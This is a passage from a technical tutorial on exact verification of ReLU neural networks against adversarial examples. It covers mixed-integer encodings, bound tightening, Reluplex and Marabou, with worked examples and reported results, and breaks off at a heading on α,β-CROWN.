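It is easy to find a feasible solution to these programs, which is unusual for mixed-integer problems. As Fischetti and Jo point out, running the network on any permitted input gives the values of all the other variables. They suggest finding good starting solutions with gradient descent and then improving them with the solver.

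### The minimum distortion in Case A

To find the minimum distortion in Case A, the solver minimises t subject to |x1| ≤ t, |x2| ≤ t and a margin of at most zero. We can let the inputs range over the whole square, because it is known to contain adversarial examples. The four activation patterns then give these conditions:

| Active units | Condition for a margin of at most 0 | Smallest t |
|---|---|---|
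| h3 | x1 ≤ −1.6 | none in the square |
| h1, h3 | 0.5·x1 + x2 ≥ 1.3 | 13/15 |
| h2, h3 | 0.5·x1 − x2 ≥ 1.3 | 13/15 |
| h1, h2, h3 | x1 ≥ 1.2 | none in the square |

With h1 and h3 active, 0.5·x1 + x2 is at most 1.5·t, so t must be at least 1.3/1.5 = 13/15. The point (13/15, 13/15) attains this bound and has the required activation pattern, so the minimum distortion is 13/15, the same value found earlier by varying the size of the square. The margin is zero at this distance and becomes negative just beyond it.

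The initial relaxation allows h1 = h2 = 0.75 at the unperturbed input (0, 0), which makes the margin −0.7. Its smallest t is therefore 0, so the solver has to split before it can rule out any distance.

If the inputs may leave the square, the nearest point in l1 distance with a margin of zero is instead (1.2, 0), at distance 1.2. Only one coordinate changes, while the l-infinity solution changes both by 13/15 and has an l1 distance of about 1.73.

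### The effect of loose bounds

The encoding stays exact if we replace l and u with looser bounds, but the relaxation becomes weaker. Several early encodings used a single constant M for both bounds, so that −M replaces l and M replaces u. In Case B, the smallest valid M is 2.5, and the initial bound on the margin is 1.2 − M:

| Constants | Initial lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| l = −2.5, u = 1.5 | −0.55 |
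| M = 2.5 | −1.3 |
| M = 10,000 | −9,998.8 |

The early encodings differed mainly in these constants. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) required only that M be "sufficiently large". They proved that their program has a solution exactly when the network can produce one of the specified outputs, and used it to check a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Cheng and colleagues computed a separate M for each neuron with interval arithmetic. Fischetti and Jo, like Tjeng and colleagues, used different constants for positive and negative inputs.

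Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of smaller constants with ten queries on a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons. With a limit of one hour per query, the solver settled three queries with M = 10,000 and four with constants from interval arithmetic. It settled eight when they computed the constants by solving small mixed-integer programs over several layers and also set the solver to split on early layers first. Computing these constants took time, however, and one query went from 2.7 seconds to 46.

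Fischetti and Jo also solved mixed-integer programs to obtain bounds. They went through the network layer by layer, computed the largest positive and negative input of each ReLU, and used these bounds for later layers. They then ran 100 searches for adversarial examples on each of five networks, with a limit of 300 seconds per search. Computing the bounds first raised the share of searches solved to proven optimality from 24 to 98 percent on a network with 54 hidden units, and from 7 to 67 percent on one with 70.

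### Progressive bound tightening

Tighter bounds take longer to compute. Solving a linear program is slower than interval arithmetic. A mixed-integer program can give the exact range of a ReLU's input, but it may be as hard to solve as the original problem.

For the unit h4 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.6) from the previous section, only the mixed-integer program shows that the unit is always inactive:

| Method | Upper bound on h4's input | Needs a 0-or-1 variable? |
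|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.4 | yes |
| Linear program | 0.65 | yes |
| Mixed-integer program | −0.1 | no |

Tjeng and colleagues use slower methods only where they can help. For each ReLU, their procedure works as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound with interval arithmetic. If it is at most 0, the ReLU is always inactive, so stop.
2. Compute a lower bound in the same way. If it is at least 0, the ReLU is always active, so stop.
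3. Otherwise, repeat both steps with linear programs and keep the better bounds.
4. If the ReLU still appears unstable, give it a 0-or-1 variable and use the best bounds in its encoding.

Stopping early does not weaken the encoding, because a stable ReLU is linear, so tighter bounds would not change its equation. A similar procedure for a maximum stops refining the bounds on a value once another value is certain to be larger.

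A solver maximizing z keeps a proven upper bound on it throughout the search, so one can stop at any time and use that bound, as Fischetti and Jo did after five minutes. Tjeng and colleagues made this point to correct Cheng and colleagues, who had written that mixed-integer programs give correct bounds only if the solver finishes. Tjeng and colleagues did not use such programs for bounds in their own main experiments.

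Fischetti and Jo computed bounds that hold for every possible image, so they could save and reuse them. Tjeng and colleagues computed new bounds for each image over only its perturbation set, a small region in which far more ReLUs are stable.

In a search for the minimum distortion, the size of this region is not known in advance, but an attack can put an upper limit on it. If PGD finds an adversarial example at distance 0.05, the closest one is no farther away, so the bounds need to hold only within 0.05. *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, builds this idea into a tool called Agrify and compares it with Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify. On about a hundred MNIST images, Agrify reduced the total time from 1,452 to 203 seconds for a network with 48 ReLUs, and from 36,495 to 1,028 seconds for one with 500.

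The smaller region may not account for the whole difference, because Agrify also computes its bounds differently. By default, it also searches only for perturbations that lead to the class with the second-highest score, so a guarantee against all wrong classes would require more searches.

### What each optimisation contributes

To measure the effect of their optimisations, Tjeng and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained with a linear relaxation, and searched for adversarial examples at ε = 0.1:

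| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Total per image | Average nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All optimisations | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs used from the start | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds valid for all images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Symmetric bounds (−M and M) | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

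A node is a part of the branch-and-bound search for which the solver solves a linear program. With all optimisations, the solver needed no nodes for more than 95 percent of the images, because the bounds alone were enough to decide those cases, so nearly all the time went into computing bounds.

Using bounds that are valid for all images increased the total time from 3.5 to 58 seconds per image. The 58 seconds exclude the one-time computation of these bounds, which took 3,593 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds per image over the 10,000 test images.

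Symmetric bounds had by far the largest effect, and most of the extra time went into computing bounds rather than solving the final program. This is probably because errors build up from layer to layer. Symmetric constants weaken the linear programs that bound later layers, so more ReLUs appear unstable, and each of them requires further linear programs.

The average time per image also depended on the solver. It was 3.5 seconds with the commercial solver Gurobi, 19 seconds with the open-source solver Cbc, and 36 seconds with GLPK, which is also open-source and timed out on almost 4 percent of the images.

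### Unstable ReLUs and running time

The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how long the search takes. Tjeng and colleagues report these averages per image, where an excluded class is one that bounds show can never have the highest score:

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Classes excluded | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | linear relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
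| MNIST, small convolutional | PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | linear relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | linear relaxation | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s |

The MNIST networks were tested at ε = 0.1 and the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but their numbers of unstable ReLUs differ by a factor of 4.5 and their running times by a factor of almost 40. The smallest network in the table took the longest. More than half of its ReLUs were unstable, and the bounds did not rule out any class.

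A few difficult images can dominate these averages. For the network trained on PGD examples, the solver needed no nodes on at least half of the images, but the hardest 1 percent required more than 20,000 nodes each.

Exact search worked on the residual network, which has over 100,000 ReLUs and connections that skip layers. The solver reached its limit of 1,200 seconds on only 0.31 percent of the test images. However, 72.93 percent of the images required no search because the network misclassified them without any perturbation. Among the rest, about 1.1 percent timed out. More than 98 percent of the network's ReLUs were stable, which is unusually high, so this result does not mean that exact search would work on an ordinarily trained network of the same size.

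Setting an existing network's smallest weights to zero can also make it easier to verify, although the guarantees then apply only to the altered network. In the network with one hidden layer, Tjeng and colleagues zeroed the smallest 80 percent of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25 percent in the second, then rescaled the rest. The share of images for which verification timed out fell from 16.5 to 3.2 percent and the average time from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error on unperturbed images rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 percent.

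### Using fewer yes-or-no variables

Some unstable ReLUs do not need a 0-or-1 variable. If a ReLU in the last hidden layer has a positive weight in the margin, lowering its output h lowers the margin, so the minimum occurs at the smallest h that the constraints allow. The constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z already make this smallest value max(0, z). If h3 in the example had the input x1 + 0.5 instead of x1 + 2, it would be unstable but still need no 0-or-1 variable. The units h1 and h2 have negative weights, so each needs one.

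Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, built an encoding on this idea. They write the ReLU as (z + |z|)/2 and drop the extra variable wherever the sign in front of |z| allows it. Maximising a quantity instead of minimising it reverses the signs, so each unstable ReLU in the last hidden layer needs a variable in only one of the two problems. This halves the total number of these variables when one computes both a lower and an upper bound. For a robustness query that only minimises the margin, the saving depends on the weights, and in Case B it is zero.

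Xu and colleagues also argue that no such saving is possible in earlier layers unless P = NP. This can be true only in the worst case, because the same reasoning applies to an unstable ReLU in an earlier layer if every weight on the paths from it to the margin is positive.

The verifier LayerABS computes bounds by treating each layer in turn as the last one, which lets it use the encoding throughout the network. It tries bound propagation first. If that fails, it encodes only the last two layers exactly, and if that also fails, it encodes the whole network exactly.

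A test of the new encoding alone compared it with a standard one on ten small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images for each network and a limit of 2,000 seconds. The new encoding settled one to six more images per network. Average time fell by 1.8 to 23.5 percent with timeouts counted as 2,000 seconds, and by 10 to 34.4 percent with timeouts excluded. But both encodings use the symmetric constant M, so it is unclear how much of this saving would remain with separate bounds l and u.

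The complete LayerABS verifier improved more on MIPVerify, mostly because it tightens bounds gradually. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, MIPVerify timed out on 47 of 100 images, while LayerABS timed out on 26 with the standard encoding and 25 with the new one. Across six networks, the new encoding reduced the average time of LayerABS, including timeouts, by 2.8 to 8.6 percent.

### Replacing the variables with products

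Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, remove the 0-or-1 variables altogether. They write each unstable ReLU as

z = p − q, h = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and p·q = 0.

The product constraint forces p or q to be zero, so h is exactly max(0, z). The problem is now continuous but no longer linear. A local solver can quickly find a solution, though not necessarily the one with the lowest margin. Because the constraints are exact, the solution corresponds to a real input, and its margin is an upper bound on the lowest margin. In practice the solver allows p·q to be slightly above zero, which changes the result by less than 0.00001.

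E-Globe combines these upper bounds with lower bounds from bound propagation and splits on unstable ReLUs to narrow the gap between them. It also uses the activation pattern of the local solution to choose the next split. The search stops when either bound determines the sign of the lowest margin, or when the gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

Li and colleagues tested the local solver on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Its upper limits were on average within 0.0005 of the true lowest margin at ε = 0.01 and within 0.003 at ε = 0.03. PGD's average gaps were 0.17 and 0.204. They report PGD upper limits for only 21 and 42 percent of the images, because they counted a run only if it found an adversarial example. This understates how often PGD gives an upper limit, since the margin at any permitted input is a valid one.

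When the exact encoding needed more than about 120 binary variables, the mixed-integer solver was typically a hundred times slower than the local solver, and many of its runs reached the 2,500-second limit. But the mixed-integer solver also proves that no lower margin exists, while the local solver can stop at a point that is lowest only among its neighbours. In Case A, the local solver could stop on the left-hand edge with a margin of 0.3, as PGD does.

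A proof of robustness has to come from the lower bounds. Li and colleagues studied the combined search in detail on only one difficult image. They classify E-Globe as formally incomplete, because the gap between the upper and lower bounds can fall below the tolerance before the search determines the sign of the minimum margin. In Case B, the initial lower bound is −0.55 and the margin at (1, 1) is 0.2, so the gap is 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.8, the search would stop without deciding whether the network is robust.

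## Reluplex: the simplex method extended to ReLUs

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for adversarial examples without the binary variable that a mixed-integer program assigns to each unstable ReLU from the start. While the simplex method runs, a ReLU's output may temporarily differ from the value its input implies. Reluplex repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits on a ReLU only if repeated repairs fail.

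### The simplex method as a search for a feasible point

To decide whether an adversarial example exists, a solver only has to find a point that satisfies all the constraints, including that the margin is at most zero, or show that there is none. The first phase of the simplex method does this. The second phase, which looks for the best such point, in this case the one with the lowest margin, is unnecessary.

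The method turns each inequality into an equation and a bound. For example, x + y ≥ 0 becomes s1 = x + y with s1 ≥ 0. These equations form the tableau. Each equation has one basic variable on the left and only non-basic variables on the right. The values of the non-basic variables determine those of the basic ones, so the equations hold throughout the search and only the bounds can be violated.

Albarghouthi works through an example with three constraints:

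- s1 = x + y, with s1 ≥ 0
- s2 = −2x + y, with s2 ≥ 2
- s3 = −10x + y, with s3 ≥ −5

All variables start at 0, so only s2 is out of bounds. An update of x to −1 raises s2 to 2. The method then pivots, which means that x and s2 swap roles. It solves the second equation for x and substitutes the result into the other two:

x = 0.5y − 0.5·s2, s1 = 1.5y − 0.5·s2, s3 = −4y + 5·s2.

Because s2 is now non-basic, it stays at 2 when y changes. Only s1, at −1, is still out of bounds. Raising y to 2/3 brings s1 to 0, and the search succeeds with x = −2/3 and y = 2/3.

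Another of Albarghouthi's examples has no solution. Its constraints are x + y ≥ 0, −x − 2y ≥ 2 and −x + y ≥ 1. With s1, s2 and s3 standing for the three left-hand sides, two pivots give

s3 = −3·s1 − 2·s2.

Since s1 is at least 0 and s2 is at least 2, s3 is at most −4 and cannot reach 1. This equation is enough to prove that the constraints contradict each other. In general, the method reports failure when a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its equation can change, within its own bounds, to bring the basic variable closer to its allowed range.

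Some sequences of pivots can make the simplex method loop forever. Bland's rule prevents this by always choosing the first suitable variable in a fixed order, so the method never returns to an earlier set of basic variables.

### What Reluplex adds

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output h. The tableau connects z to the previous layer and h to the next one, but no equation connects z to h. Reluplex keeps a separate list of these pairs and adds the following rules to those of the simplex method:

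| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the input | h differs from max(0, z), and z is non-basic | Sets z to the value of h |
| Repair the output | h differs from max(0, z), and h is non-basic | Sets h to max(0, z) |
| Pivot for a repair | z or h is basic | Makes it non-basic, so that a repair can change it |
| Split | The bounds on z allow both signs | Searches the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately |
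| Succeed | All bounds hold and all pairs agree | Returns SAT |

A repair can push another variable out of bounds, and correcting that variable can break a pair again. Katz and colleagues repaired a pair only when all variables were within bounds. They counted the repairs and repair pivots for each pair and split on its ReLU when the count reached five, a threshold they chose by experiment.

An ordinary SMT solver has to treat a ReLU as a choice between two sets of linear constraints, and may have to check every activation pattern. Reluplex would do the same if it applied the split rule to every ReLU at the start. By delaying the splits, it can avoid splitting a ReLU if its pair already agrees or if one repair is enough.

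### An example solved without a split

Katz and colleagues illustrate the rules with a network that has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. The first ReLU receives x, the second receives −x, and y is the sum of their outputs. The query is whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce a y between 0.5 and 1. They describe the network as returning its input unchanged, which is true for the inputs in the query, but for negative inputs it returns the absolute value.

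Let p and P be the input and output of the first ReLU, and q and Q those of the second. The tableau starts with three equations:

- a1 = −x + p
- a2 = x + q
- a3 = −P − Q + y

The lower and upper bounds of a1, a2 and a3 are all 0, which forces p = x, q = −x and y = P + Q in any solution. P and Q must be at least 0, while p and q have no bounds. The search takes five steps:

| Step | x | y | p | P | q | Q | a1 | a2 | a3 |
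|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Raise y to its lower bound | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot a3 with P, return a3 to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Repair the first pair by raising p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Pivot a1 with x, return a1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
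| 5. Pivot a2 with q, return a2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After step 2 all bounds hold, but P is 0.5 while p is 0, so the first pair violates its ReLU constraint. Step 3 repairs the pair, and steps 4 and 5 carry the change back to the input and on to the second ReLU. Both pairs then satisfy their constraints, and Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without fixing in advance which ReLU was active.

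The other repair would have led to a loop. After step 2, Reluplex could pivot P with a3 and lower P to 0. This returns a3 to 0.5, its value after step 1, and correcting a3 raises P back to 0.5. The cycle could repeat forever under the rules. Each round uses one repair pivot and one repair, so with a threshold of five, the counter forces a split in the third round.

### Deriving bounds and learning from contradictions

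Every equation in the tableau also limits its basic variable. To find a lower bound, Reluplex takes the lowest value of each variable with a positive coefficient and the highest value of each variable with a negative one. This is interval arithmetic, but each pivot rewrites the equations, so the same bounds can yield tighter results than the network's original equations would. If the lower bound of a ReLU's input or output rises above 0, the ReLU must be active. If the upper bound of its input falls below 0, it must be inactive. In either case, Reluplex doesn't need to split on that ReLU.

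Case B of the example network shows how much this can save. There, h3 is always active and the margin is m = 1.2 + 0.5·x1 − h1 − h2. A search for an adversarial example assumes that m ≤ 0. Suppose Reluplex splits on h1:

- **h1 inactive.** Then h2 = 1.2 + 0.5·x1 − m, which is at least 0.7, so h2 must be active. This makes the margin 1.7 − 0.5·x1 + x2. It is at least 0.2 on the square, which contradicts m ≤ 0.
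- **h1 active.** Then h2 = 1.7 − 0.5·x1 − x2 − m, which is at least 0.2, so h2 must again be active. The margin becomes 2.2 − 1.5·x1, which is at least 0.7, another contradiction.

One split therefore proves Case B robust. The branch-and-bound search in the previous section also had to split on h2, because it minimised the margin without constraining the margin to be at most zero. A mixed-integer solver can make the same deductions if its program includes this constraint.

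Katz and colleagues observed a similar effect on real networks. After Reluplex had split on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the derived bounds often determined whether each remaining ReLU was active or inactive. Deriving bounds takes time, so Reluplex updated the bounds of one variable after each pivot and went through the whole tableau only once every few thousand pivots.

A contradiction between bounds shows that the current combination of splits is impossible. Reluplex then returns to an earlier split, though not always the most recent one. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. The last three did not contribute to the contradiction, so Reluplex can undo them all at once instead of trying their other cases. This is a simple form of conflict analysis, a standard technique in satisfiability solvers.

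Reluplex can also narrow the search by raising the lower bound of a ReLU's input to 0 when it is only slightly negative, and then treating the ReLU as active. Any adversarial example it finds this way is real, but if it finds none, one may still exist in the part of the search space it excluded.

### Why the answers are correct

Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is sound and complete when it uses exact arithmetic.

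A SAT answer is correct because pivots only rewrite the equations, updates keep them true, and bounds only tighten during the search. An assignment that satisfies all the current bounds and ReLU constraints therefore satisfies every constraint in the original problem.

Reluplex answers UNSAT only when every case ends in failure, which cannot happen if a solution exists. Updates and pivots do not change any bounds, and derived bounds follow from the equations, so none of these steps can exclude the solution. A split leaves the solution in at least one of the two cases. In that case, some non-basic variable can still move within its bounds, so the failure rule cannot apply.

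Completeness means that some sequence of rules always leads to an answer. One such sequence first splits on every ReLU, then solves each case with the simplex method and Bland's rule. The threshold strategy also finishes, because it limits the number of repairs before each split and there are finitely many ReLUs to split on.

The 2017 split rule is not enough for this argument because it only changes a bound on z, and z ≥ 0 does not by itself force h to equal z. Albarghouthi's version adds the equation h = z in the active case and h = 0 in the inactive case, so a solution to the remaining linear problem always satisfies the ReLUs.

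The 2017 program used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could still affect its answers.

### The aircraft networks of 2017

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes in total and were a possible replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft hardware.

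Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five inputs are the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score determines the advisory. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

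Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out errors between the simulated cases. Reluplex searched whole regions of inputs for violations of ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time (s) | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
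| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 82,882 | 372,903 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 19,355 | 58,914 |
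| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 19,944 | 88,520 |

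The times and splits are totals over the networks that Reluplex finished. Of the 171 combinations of network and property, it proved the property in 130, found violations in 36 and timed out on five. The finished queries ran for about ten days in total.

The size of the input region probably explains much of the variation in running time. Property 4 covers distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and a single heading for the intruder, and checking it took about five minutes per network. Property 6 covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet, and checking it took about two days for one network. Property 7, which timed out, covers almost the full range of distances and all angles.

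For property 1, the maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47 across the networks. A complete tree of that depth would have more than 10^14 branches, but Reluplex made only about 37,000 splits per network. The average maximum depth was at most 69 for every property, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network.

The engineers later judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining.

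These properties concern large regions of inputs, but Katz and colleagues also searched for adversarial perturbations. They chose five arbitrary inputs to one network and tested each with five values of ε. The results for three of them were:

| ε | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | robust, 57 s | robust, 1 s | robust, 6 s |
| 0.025 | robust, 609 s | robust, 53 s | robust, 221 s |
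| 0.05 | example found, 24 s | robust, 99 s | robust, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | example found, 239 s | robust, 436 s | robust, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | example found, 135 s | robust, 863 s | robust, 14,560 s |

Point 2 was also robust at ε = 0.1. The minimum distortion for point 4 was between 0.025 and 0.05. At point 5, increasing ε tenfold made the proof take more than 2,400 times as long. At point 1, finding an adversarial example at ε = 0.05 was much faster than proving that none existed at 0.025.

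Reluplex can also test robustness for all inputs at once by placing two copies of the network side by side. It then searches for two inputs within a given distance of each other whose outputs differ by more than a chosen amount. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is no longer restricted to a small region. Katz and colleagues managed such proofs only for small networks.

### Marabou and the sum of violations

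In 2019, Katz, Barrett and others released Marabou, a new implementation of Reluplex with its own simplex engine and support for max-pooling. At first it kept Reluplex's method of repairing one pair at a time.

That method has a weakness, as the loop in the two-ReLU example shows. A repair looks at a single ReLU and ignores the effect on all the other constraints. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* introduced an alternative called DeepSoI, which reduces the total disagreement of all the ReLUs while keeping the linear constraints satisfied. It starts from the triangle relaxation, in which h is never below 0 or z, and measures the violation of each ReLU as

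min(h, h − z).

This is zero exactly when h = max(0, z). If the sum of the violations is zero, the solution is a real adversarial example.

A linear program cannot minimise this sum directly because each term contains a minimum. DeepSoI therefore chooses one of the two expressions for each ReLU, h to treat the unit as inactive or h − z to treat it as active. This makes the sum linear, so the simplex method can minimise it. If the result is above zero, DeepSoI switches the expression for one random ReLU and solves again. It always accepts a change that lowers the sum, and it accepts one that raises the sum by d with probability e^(−10d). Accepting some increases helps it leave a set of choices that no single change would improve. After two rejected changes, DeepSoI stops and the solver splits on a ReLU.

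In Case A, the relaxation allows h1 = h2 = 1.125 at the point (1, 0), where both real units output 0.5. DeepSoI starts with both units set to active, which gives a smallest possible sum of 0.3. Switching either unit to inactive lowers this minimum to zero. With h2 inactive, for instance, the linear program can return the adversarial corner (1, 1), which PGD does not reach from (1, 0).

In Case B, the smallest sum is 0.7 if the guesses agree and 0.2 if they differ. The sum stays above zero in all four combinations, which proves robustness. A larger network has too many combinations to try, so proofs normally depend on case splits.

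DeepSoI also helps choose the splits. It records how much the sum changes whenever it reverses the guess for a ReLU, and the solver splits on the ReLU with the largest recent effect. Early in the search, when there are few records, the solver uses a fixed order instead.

The experiments covered 990 queries on image networks, each with a one-hour limit. A version of Marabou that solved only the linear relaxation before each split settled 463 queries. Adding DeepSoI while keeping the same rule for choosing splits raised this to 711, and switching to the new rule raised it to 730.

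### Marabou 2.0

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSoI has replaced the Reluplex repairs as Marabou's default. Marabou still uses the simplex method, but now to minimise the sum of violations as well as to find feasible points. Users can replace its simplex engine with the commercial solver Gurobi. Like Reluplex in 2017, Marabou delays case splits for as long as it can and uses bounds to settle ReLUs without splitting.

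Marabou 2.0 now derives many of these bounds from the whole network instead of from single equations. By default, it runs CROWN-style bound propagation after each split and passes the new bounds to the search.

Marabou 2.0 also makes splits faster. Adding an equation such as h = z during the search would force the simplex engine to recompute its tableau, so Marabou 2.0 introduces the difference a = h − z at the start, with a ≥ 0. It makes the ReLU active by setting the upper bound of a to 0, and inactive by setting the upper bound of h to 0. The equations stay the same throughout the search. Wu and colleagues found that this change more than halved the simplex engine's running time. It also saves memory, because the solver no longer stores a copy of the tableau at each split.

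Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries, and at least ten times as fast on 263, in a comparison using one processor core and no external solver. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

Marabou can also produce a proof certificate when it returns UNSAT. For each case, the certificate contains a combination of the equations, and the bounds contradict this combination, as they do the equation for s3 in Albarghouthi's second example. A separate program can check these combinations without repeating the search. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, covering more than 1.46 million cases in total. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99 percent of the cases, and an SMT solver confirmed the rest.

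### Reusing conflicts between queries

A binary search for the minimum distortion runs many similar queries on the same network, and solvers usually start each one from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, changed Marabou to record each combination of active and inactive ReLUs it finds to be impossible, and to keep these conflicts for later queries. A satisfiability solver checks each new case against the recorded conflicts, and can reject the case immediately or work out the state of further ReLUs.

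A conflict stays valid if the new query has the same or stricter constraints, so it carries over from a larger ε to a smaller one but not the reverse. In Case A at ε = 0.875, for example, h1 and h2 cannot both be active at an adversarial example, since that would require x1 ≥ 1.2. If the solver records this conflict, it can mark h2 inactive as soon as it makes h1 active in the next query, at ε = 0.8125. Conflicts from the earlier query at ε = 0.75 may not hold at 0.8125, so the solver must ignore them.

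Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the minimum adversarial distortion, to within 0.001, for each of 1,000 MNIST images. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185. More than 80 percent of the searches still ran out of time.

The gain was larger when Marabou divided a difficult input region into smaller ones, because each part can use all the conflicts from the region that contains it. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. In a third test, which looked for small sets of pixels that are enough to determine a network's prediction, reuse reduced the average set only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

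### Conv-Reluplex

The original Reluplex program handles only fully connected networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use it on convolutional networks. The method runs an image through the convolutional and pooling layers and stores the resulting features. Reluplex then searches a box around these features for values that the fully connected layers misclassify.

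If it finds any such features, Xu and colleagues then try to construct an image that produces them. To reverse max-pooling, they lower every value that exceeds the new maximum for its group. To reverse a convolution followed by ReLUs, they solve a linear program. Its constraints are that each ReLU's input must equal its output where the output is positive, and be at most 0 where the output is 0. The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. If the linear program has no solution, they discard the features as spurious.

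A test of Reluplex used a small MNIST network with 94.98 percent accuracy. For one image of a 6, Reluplex found no misclassified inputs when each feature could change by up to 0.2. At 0.3, it found inputs that the network classified as a 5, and at 0.5 it also found some that the network classified as an 8.

These results do not establish whether the network is robust to small changes in the pixels. A proof for the box of features applies to an image only if its features lie inside that box. The linear program also does not limit how far the new image may be from the original. When it has many solutions, Xu and colleagues choose one by maximising or minimising the sum of the pixels, which does not favour images close to the original. Their reversal of max-pooling never raises a value, so if a new maximum is higher than every value in its group, the reconstructed image will not produce it.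 One therefore has to run the network on the image to check that it is misclassified.

Marabou avoids these problems by encoding the convolutional layers directly, so it searches over the pixels themselves. The DeepSoI experiments included convolutional networks with up to 5,196 ReLUs.

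## Branch and bound with fast bounds: how current complete solvers combine the methods

Mixed-integer solvers and Reluplex come from different fields, but both divide a problem into parts and discard the parts that cannot contain an adversarial example. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound, which mixed-integer solvers use anyway. So is Planet, the solver Ehlers built around the triangle relaxation. The solvers differ in how they bound each part, which ReLU they split and which part they work on next:

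| | Mixed-integer solver | Reluplex (2017) | Current solvers such as α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on a part | Linear program with triangles | Simplex method with a looser relaxation | Bound propagation with optimised parameters |
| ReLU to split | General rules for 0-or-1 variables | One that has needed repeated repairs | One whose split should raise the bound most |
| Next part | General rules of the solver | No particular priority | Many unresolved parts at once |
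| Search for adversarial examples | Solutions found along the way | Repairs of single ReLUs | Gradient attack before and during the search |

Reluplex's relaxation is looser because it replaces the sloping top edge of the triangle with the flat limit h ≤ u. In Case B, this lowers the initial bound on the margin from −0.55 to −2.3.

Bunel and colleagues then changed these choices one at a time. Their solver recomputed the bounds on every neuron after each split, whereas Planet built its relaxation only once. This took about 2 seconds per part, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex, but the tighter bounds meant the solver needed far fewer parts. On 188 ACAS Xu queries, their best version settled 98.4 percent with a limit of one hour per query, while Reluplex settled 79.3 percent with two hours.

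Current solvers have moved in the opposite direction. They use bounds that take very little time to compute and process far more parts.

### The order of steps in α,β-CROWN

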